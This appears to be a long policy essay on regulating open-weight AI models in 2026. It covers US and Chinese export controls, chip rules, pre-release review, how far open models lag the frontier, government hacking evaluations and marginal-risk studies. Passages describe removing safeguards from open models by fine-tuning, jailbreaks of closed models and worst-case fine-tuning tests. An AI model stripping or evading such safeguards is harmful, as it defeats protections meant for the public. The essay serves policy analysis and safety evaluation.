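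Outside researchers may find alignment problems that a developer misses, which is a reason to publish a model's weights. Mowshowitz relays Neil Chowdhury's suggested compromise, that companies could let selected researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights. This would preserve some of the research benefit, but the company would choose who gets access, and the weights might still leak.

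### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser, has accused Anthropic for more than a year of using fear to win rules that protect it from competitors. In October 2025 he called this "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he warned that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China carried on without the same constraints (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

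OpenAI has faced the same suspicion. When it called for strengthening California's safety law, Fortune cited an expert who thought a stronger law might hinder competitors as well as help prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei replied to the charge in a post on X, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. The tests he supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for models further behind. He also said that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but the exemption covers only the law's heaviest duties.

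Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replies more generally that food-safety rules are probably easier for big restaurant chains to follow than for family businesses, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so there are many more potential competitors. But it does show that a rule can be worth having even if it somewhat favours large companies.

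Sacks's charge is weak for ordinary startups, most of which would never come near the thresholds. It is stronger for companies like Reflection or Moonshot that want to publish models close to the frontier. The tests would cover these companies, which are also the open developers most able to push down Anthropic's prices. Anthropic also has a grievance against Moonshot over the alleged distillation of Fable. The Next Web made this point but added that it did not make the safety case wrong.

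### The charge of a ban in effect

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that Amodei would permit open-weight models while banning the conditions that make good ones possible. The programmer Xe Iaso (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, writing that advocating what amounts to a ban is the same as advocating a ban.

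Masnick is most critical of the distillation measure. He argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, stopping distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This would be a good objection to a measure against misuse, but Amodei proposed this one mainly to keep China's government from catching up. A test before public release does nothing about a model that an army keeps for itself. Masnick could still reply that the measure protects Anthropic's revenue whatever its purpose.

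He also expects mandatory testing to turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. An exemption for less capable models would spare most developers the testing, but open models keep improving. Alexander called Anthropic's statement ambiguous because Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right and nothing else changes, the best open models would soon fail the tests.

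### Could an open model pass?

A dangerous model tested as shipped can pass by refusing harmful requests, but the refusals may not last. Özcan and colleagues found that hundreds of versions without safeguards had appeared since OpenAI released gpt-oss. A serious test therefore has to measure what the model can do without safeguards.

Weak models can pass such a test, as gpt-oss did when OpenAI ran its own version, so the requirement does not ban open weights in general.

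The case is different for a model with strong hacking ability. If two such models were identical, with filters that block most attacks, but one was closed and the other open, the closed one might pass the test because its developer controls the filters and can suspend accounts, while the open one would fail because its users control everything. Masnick's description is accurate for models like this, and the test is meant to ban their release.

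MacCarthy plays down the difference between open and closed models, noting that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or get around them through distillation. But the developer of a closed model can refuse to train on suspicious data and can cut off a customer it catches. His stronger point is that a test is ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail it. Mowshowitz argues that a law cannot both let anyone publish any model, regardless of the consequences, and prevent the catastrophes that published models might cause.

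One way a very capable open model might still pass is for its developer to remove the dangerous knowledge from it, so that taking off the safeguards reveals nothing useful. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as promising. Removing dangerous knowledge seems harder for hacking than for biology, because finding a security flaw takes much the same skills as fixing one.

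Defences might also improve. A model that could break into thousands of companies today might be fairly harmless after those companies have repaired their software. Özcan and colleagues would judge a release under "current conditions", so the same model could be judged differently later. A developer could then keep a model closed at first, let defenders use it, and publish the weights later.

Examiners could ask only whether a model adds danger beyond what people can already download. OpenAI used a standard like this for gpt-oss when it concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. This standard is sensible for a single release but works badly over many. Each new model could pass while being slightly more dangerous than the last, then become part of the baseline for the next. After ten such releases, the public could have a model that would have failed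 against the original baseline.

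## The limits proposed and how each would work

In early December 2026 the United States had no federal rule written to stop a company from publishing the weights of its best model. It had banned one Chinese developer's products from civilian agencies, tightened its controls on chips, and set up a voluntary review that reportedly does not cover open models. Most other limits were still proposals. Some would apply to the developer before release, some to whoever hosts or uses the model afterwards, and some to the chips needed to train the next one.

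### A bar on Chinese models

This limit depends on where a model comes from, regardless of what it can do. On 8 July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the government was unhappy about American companies switching to Chinese models to cut costs.

A 2019 executive order already lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. In June 2024 the department used the order to stop Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States. Existing customers could legally keep the software, but it was of little use without Kaspersky's updates. A similar order could stop Moonshot from selling Americans access to Kimi K3, but anyone who had the weights could keep using them, because a downloaded model works without its developer. A wider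 ban would have to apply to the users themselves, or to the American companies that host the model for them.

A ban on Chinese models would also need to define which models count as Chinese. Companies could avoid the ban with a little fine-tuning if it left out modified versions, but including them would cover American products built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2. Inspectors cannot see which weights a company runs on its own servers, so enforcement would rely heavily on audits and whistle-blowers.

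The clearest decision since July is much narrower. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published a directive telling 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems (*Beijing Hits Back*, 2026). The order behind it dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. China's commerce ministry objected to "discriminatory restrictive measures" and described the order as covering Chinese companies' AI in general (*China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). But *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) and the other reports name only DeepSeek.

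The department says it worries that DeepSeek's products might send sensitive federal data to China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, which runs on the company's servers, but not to avoid running DeepSeek's weights on an agency's own machines, which sends the developer nothing. The directive nevertheless covers outside companies' software built on DeepSeek's technology, so firms that sell to the government will have to know which model their products use. The immediate effect is probably small, since no agency had publicly disclosed using DeepSeek before the order.

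MacCarthy (2026) proposes in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that Chinese models undergo the same mandatory safety tests as all other models, with no criterion based on origin.

### What an Entity List designation does

Once the Commerce Department adds a company to the Entity List, anyone who wants to send it American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. Americans may still buy from the company and download what it publishes, including any models.

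The best example is Z.ai, which the department listed in January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu. The company has kept releasing open-weight models, including GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used in July.

Listing Moonshot would therefore not affect K3's weights. It would make it harder for the company to get chips and American software, which could slow its next model, and it might deter American hosts and investors. Moonshot could try to buy through intermediaries, as other Chinese companies have. There is no clear public sign that the department has listed Moonshot since Scott Bessent's warning in July.

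### Export controls on the models themselves

The Biden administration wrote the first US export rule for model weights in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, because there was little point in restricting models weaker than one anyone could download. Each more powerful open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

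Just Security links the exemption partly to the backlash against California's SB 1047, and argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective". The exemption also had a legal reason, since American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

The government's next attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told one company, Anthropic, that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Lawfare reported that officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. The directive also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, because American law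 treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department lifted the directive nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be true, but officials also got those safeguards in exchange for lifting it. The episode shows that the government can quickly force changes to a closed model, because the developer can still change it.

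A directive like this would not work on published weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw access to them. The government would have to send it before publication. Even then, a company barred from selling its model to foreigners could arguably avoid the restriction by publishing the weights, because public technology is exempt.

The Commerce Department could change its rules so that export controls cover the weights of very capable models even when they are posted online. It made a similar change in 2020 for computer files that can directly produce gun parts. Publishing the weights without a licence would then be an offence. The rule would apply only to anyone subject to American law, so a developer in Beijing could still publish.

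### Controls on chips and rented computing

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights "at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates for these chokepoints come before a model's weights are published. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and a government can count and license chips far more easily than it can track copies of the weights.

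Chinese companies have been able to rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, effective immediately. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The department also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

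Enforcement is the weak point because a data centre can identify only the customer who signs the contract, and that customer may be a shell company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, who publicised the July letter, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

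The rule may also face a legal challenge. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access because, he told Congress, existing controls did not cover it. The House passed the bill. If Lawler was right, a data centre could argue that the department has claimed a power Congress has not yet given it. The June directive raised a similar question, since Anthropic's foreign customers also relied on remote access.

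Chip controls affect open and closed developers alike, and they don't test whether a finished model is safe. A Chinese company with fewer chips could still publish a dangerous model, though later. Just Security similarly argues in an August article that controls may "buy time" but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### China's export controls

In July it was unclear whether Beijing would let Chinese companies keep releasing open-weight models. Many observers took President Xi's call for openness that month as a sign that it would. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech, and thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

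On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Comments closed on 15 November. Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way, and name the recipient, destination, technology and intended use. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

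The draft treats open release more gently than some private sales. According to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, a set of answers to reporters:

- releasing restricted AI technology as open source would get a nearly automatic licence;
- installing a restricted model for use abroad would need a licence, though an automatic one might be available if the developer used its own overseas cloud;
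- selling access through an API, a website or an app would not count as exporting the model;
- technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls.

The banned technologies are the difficult cases, because no licence can exempt them. The ministry's examples include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, but it put AI that helps find software vulnerabilities in the milder, restricted group. A model that is good at repairing software can probably do both, so whether it is banned depends heavily on the technical definitions. Officials could read the ban broadly enough to stop China's most capable models from being open, or so narrowly that it covers only specialised hacking tools.

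A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that neither company had confirmed this. The account also said the rules would ban exports of large models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data".

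A company could avoid the controls by keeping its model in China and serving foreign users through an API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this would let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors transfers of the technology itself. The API option would also give developers a slight reason to prefer closed models, but only a slight one because licences to export open-source models would be easy to get.

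### The American review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for dangerous abilities. In August, the White House previewed the detailed framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

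Only unnamed sources have described how the framework treats open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three who said the framework would focus on the cybersecurity risks of the leading American products and would not apply to open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), published the same day, cites people familiar with the meeting who said that open models were exempt for now but that officials were considering adding them.

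Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the White House by name for blocking publication of the text, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a public-records request for it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepted that the government might classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the text was still secret in mid-October and it was unclear which models it covered.

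If the reports are right, the exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A 30-day review is most useful for these models because their developers cannot correct them after release. The exemption also gives companies that want to avoid the review a reason to publish their weights. The best argument for it is that open models were less capable than the leading closed ones, so officials with few testers were right to review the closed ones first. This argument weakens as open models improve.

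A developer can also decline, since the order creates no duty. Conner's full title nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company might feel obliged to take part because the June directive had just shown that the Commerce Department could make a developer switch off its best models. The department has much less to threaten an open-weight developer with after the weights are released.

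### Proposals in Congress

A binding law would make testing mandatory. A Senate draft would let the government block models it finds unsafe. An older bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers that refuse would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights would presumably count as deployment, because it makes the model available to outsiders.

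In September, OpenAI asked for rules that would be based on a model's abilities but cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, which would exempt most open developers. However, a company with modest funding could use distillation to build a model with dangerous abilities. A law based on funding would exempt that company, even though a law based on abilities would cover it.

Dario Amodei's November proposals would apply to both open and closed developers and would take effect earlier, during training. A government that could stop a training run would have less need for a special rule about publication. Developers could avoid such a law by training in a country that doesn't have a similar one.

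None of these proposals had become law by early December. For models already public, a regulator could at most order the developer and American hosts to take down their copies.

A power to block publication would also raise a constitutional question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can read them as an explanation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

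The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and a burden of proof on the censor. A testing law could meet these conditions with a fixed deadline and published criteria. A secret framework would be much harder to defend if the government made it compulsory.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in steps, first to its own testers, then through a paid service, then perhaps to approved researchers, and finally as a public download. Each step gives people time to find problems before the next. Just Security prefers a similar approach, in which the form of release depends on each model's risks. A law could require staged release, but so far developers have mostly done it by choice.

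OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published their own copy of the full-sized model, which in practice ended the delay on the largest version after about six months.

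Staged release works best when the developer is well ahead of everyone else. Copying a frontier model now costs far more than copying GPT-2 did, so two students could not do it, but a company with enough chips might. Defenders also have to use the delay to make release safer. If nobody repairs the software a model can break into, publishing the model after six months is as dangerous as publishing it immediately.

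### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Stout wants the government to abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims, and suggests looking at the companies that provide access to models. A law might require them to check who their customers are, filter dangerous requests, keep records and close the accounts of people who misuse the service.

A duty on hosts would cover much of the use of models as large as K3, because most people rent these models from a host. It is also one of the few measures that would affect weights already published, since it would apply to whoever runs the model today, and a host could turn on new filters within hours.

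Criminals could avoid the duty by using a host in another country or buying their own hardware. It would not apply to small models run on a laptop. If hosts had to keep records of every prompt, customers would also lose some of what they like about open models, especially privacy. A narrower version could apply only to models above a capability threshold.

The Commerce Department proposed a similar plan in January 2024, under which American cloud companies would have verified their foreign customers and reported those training very large models. The Biden administration left office without completing it. November's rule on overseas data centres uses the same method, but it is meant to keep chips from Chinese developers and has little to do with how anyone uses a finished model.

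### Rewards in place of restrictions

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For open-weight models, those conditions might include testing a model with its safeguards removed and publishing the results. A developer could ignore the conditions, but it would then have to defend itself in court if someone used its model to cause serious harm.

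A safe harbour that protects developers from lawsuits in return for testing works better the more they fear being sued. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what strangers do with their weights, few companies would pay for expensive tests to get that protection. If the risk is large, the safe harbour could change developers' behaviour without requiring them to get a licence or wait for approval. It would give a Chinese developer with no American assets little reason to run the tests. It also cannot stop a reckless company from publishing its weights, so it is poorly suited to the worst cases and works better for ordinary releases.

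A House bill would promote American open models and restrict no one. If it produced good models, some users would switch to them from Chinese ones without a ban. The bill alone would not address misuse, though the government could require safety tests as a condition of any funding it gave out.

### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Effect on weights already published | Easiest way around it | Status in early December 2026 |
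|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on Chinese models | Origin | US users or hosts | Copies remain, but lawful use falls | Fine-tune or rename the model | Reported under discussion in July; civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek |
| Entity List | Commerce Department decision about a company | Suppliers of US goods and technology | None | Buy through intermediaries | Z.ai listed since January 2025; threatened for others in July |
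| 2025 rule on weights | Closed model above 10^26 operations | Exporters | Exempt | Publish the weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Directive to one company | Commerce Department letter | That company | None | Use another supplier | Lifted after nearly three weeks |
| Rule on rented computing | Remote use of advanced US chips | Overseas data centres and chip sellers | None | Rent through a shell company | In force since 16 November |
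| China's export list | Listed AI technology | Chinese exporters | Exempt | Offer access through an API | Draft published in October; registration required meanwhile |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced model nearing release | Volunteers | None | Decline, or publish the weights | Framework secret; open models reportedly exempt as of August |
| Law with power to block | Failed safety test | Developers within US reach | Hosts might have to remove copies | Publish from abroad | Proposed |
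| Staged release | Each step's safety findings | The developer | None | Wait for a rival to publish | Mostly voluntary |
| Duties on hosts | Hosting a covered model | Hosts and cloud companies | Can limit rented use | Use own hardware or a foreign host | Proposed |
| Safe harbour | Developer meets set conditions | Nobody | None | Ignore it | Proposed |

### Whether a national limit helps when foreign weights are a download away

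The usual objection to a ban is that published weights easily cross borders. Technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes in Tech Policy Press, says, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," and adds that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, likewise asks whether anyone could implement a ban at all.

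This is a strong objection to banning the use of models that are already public. It is weaker against a limit on publication, which can still delay public access to dangerous abilities. If an American company holds back a model in January and a foreign company publishes one with the same abilities in May, the delay is four months. If the foreign model is already out, the limit only deprives people of an American alternative.

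An American limit matters most when it stops the release of a model more dangerous than any other that people can download. In 2026 the strongest open models were mostly Chinese, so a rule that applied only in the United States would have delayed little. That would change if Meta, Nvidia or OpenAI decided to publish a model nearly as capable as its best closed one, and it could be worth having a rule ready in case that happens.

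The June directive is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after Anthropic received the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so the directive cannot have caused Z.ai to build it. Customers could switch to other models, which matters to Anthropic's sales. GLM-5.2 would be an equally good substitute for hackers only if it matched Mythos 5 at hacking, and its popularity with businesses does not show whether it does.

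National rules can also reach some foreign models indirectly. Many people use K3 through American hosts, and an American law could bind those hosts wherever the weights came from. Pressure on hosts would partly limit access to models too large to run at home. It would do very little to limit the use of small models, and it wouldn't stop a foreign government or criminal group with its own data centre.

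Only an agreement between the main producing countries would deal with the problem at its source. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. They also seem to share at least one fear. China's commerce ministry justified its draft partly by the danger of non-state groups getting AI that writes malicious code, and American officials said they feared something similar from Mythos.

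Each government would still have to trust the other's tests, and neither would want to reveal exactly how well its models can hack. An agreement would also need to include other countries with capable developers, such as France, because a company could otherwise publish from there. But either country could start testing frontier open models before publication without building an entirely new system. China already requires its developers to register before exporting listed AI technology, though for now it plans to approve open releases almost automatically. The United States has begun to examine models before release but reportedly leaves out open ones.

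## How far open models trail the frontier and what harm they add

The further open models trail closed ones, the longer defenders have to prepare for a dangerous ability. Researchers can now measure this delay reasonably well, but they know much less about how much harm each release adds.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Researchers can measure how far open models trail the frontier in two ways. They can find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open model on a test and count the months between the two releases. They can also subtract the open model's score from the best closed score and divide by the number of points the frontier gains in a year, which gives the lag in years.

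Both methods need a scale that covers many models. Epoch AI, a research institute, merges many benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 the record was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An open model at 167 would therefore be half a year behind:

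(174 − 167) ÷ 14 = 0.5 years

Kimi K3 had the highest score of any open-weight model in Epoch's data of 1 September, at 157.33. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July, the leader was Claude Fable 5 at 162.48, so the points method gives:

(162.48 − 157.33) ÷ 14 = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months

The first closed model to score at least as high as K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before K3.

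The two methods don't always agree this well. Against November's record of 174, K3 is 14 months behind when measured by points but only eight when measured by time. The top score rose by nearly 12 points between June and November, about twice the usual pace, so dividing the point gap by the usual pace exaggerates the delay. Counting time is safer when progress is uneven. K3 may no longer be the right model to compare, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in August and is not in the September data.

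Epoch AI also averaged the gap over the first five months of 2026 and found that open models trailed by four months, or 8 points. The four-month figure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average gap grows to six months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is equivalent to about seven months.

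### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), regularly test open models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department.

In September 2025, CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek found that its models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST published the evaluation with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". In November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier on tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek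 V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

Lutnick's department promotes American AI, so his tone is a reason to check these results. Epoch's index supports the estimate for V4 Pro. The model scored 149.24, and the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier.

AISI has concentrated on hacking. For its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The tasks range from ones that need only a technical background to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

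AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

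UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score for turning known browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
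| ExploitBench: attacks that could run any code on the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete solutions | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

How far K3 lags behind the frontier depends on which result is used. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. K3 completed it once, about three months later. But K3 averaged 17 steps, below Mythos's 22 and barely above the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. K3 had not caught up at all on the most serious kind of browser attack.

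### Why a gap in months can mislead

How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail the frontier depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares overall ability and hacking separately. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Epoch row below compares the September scores directly.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Delay |
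|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The same open model is estimated to be either three or seven months behind the frontier, so a politician can honestly cite a figure to argue that the gap is small or large.

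Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than the gap measured by its index. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and the index cannot include models that nobody outside has tested.

Two other factors make open models more dangerous than their scores imply. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, but a determined attacker would. They are also cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. The extra attempts help only if the open model sometimes succeeds.

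The gap in dangerous skills is more useful for judging misuse than the average gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its separate index of hacking ability, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

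### Marginal risk

A model can be close to the frontier and still do little harm. What matters in judging a release is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
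2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse. Researchers often showed that a model could help with something harmful without checking whether a search engine would have helped just as much.

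The framework can be applied to a case from October, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The threat is that criminals could attack people in the days between a fix becoming public and their browser updating. This risk is old, because skilled programmers have long been able to work out a flaw from its fix. The main defence, updating browsers quickly and automatically, is also old.

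The fourth step is the hardest. A specialist's time would often cost far more than $1,000, so the model probably brings such attacks within reach of more people. But it should be compared with older open models and with closed models that criminals can trick, and we can't tell from the price alone how many criminals would attempt the attacks. The fifth step is fairly encouraging for browsers, because their makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Makers of equipment that owners rarely update don't have such an easy remedy. The largest assumption is that an ordinary criminal could repeat what Epoch's researchers did.

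My overall estimate would be a real but modest increase for browsers and a larger one for neglected devices.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk with a fine-tuning test before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

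The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might slightly increase what people could do in biology beyond what other open models already allowed, but not substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

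The comparison with o3 is more important. OpenAI's safety framework defines "High" capability in biology by how much more a model helps a novice than the tools of 2021 did. That baseline is fixed, while the baseline of existing open models rises with every release.

OpenAI's finding also applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have improved a great deal since. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.69, o3 scored 147.06, and Kimi K3 scored ten points higher than o3. The finding was a good reason to release gpt-oss, but it isn't evidence that Kimi K3 is safe.

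### Whether models help novices in biology

Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". The most informative studies randomly assign people to work with a model or with only the internet, and their results differ widely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems at a computer. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

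*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on tasks like those virologists do. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone. These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference in completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold improvement.

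Together, the studies suggest that models help people much more with knowledge than with laboratory work, which takes practice. A developer that relies on written tests may therefore overestimate the danger from novices. But the laboratory trial is only mildly reassuring, because a 1.4-fold improvement would matter if many people tried.

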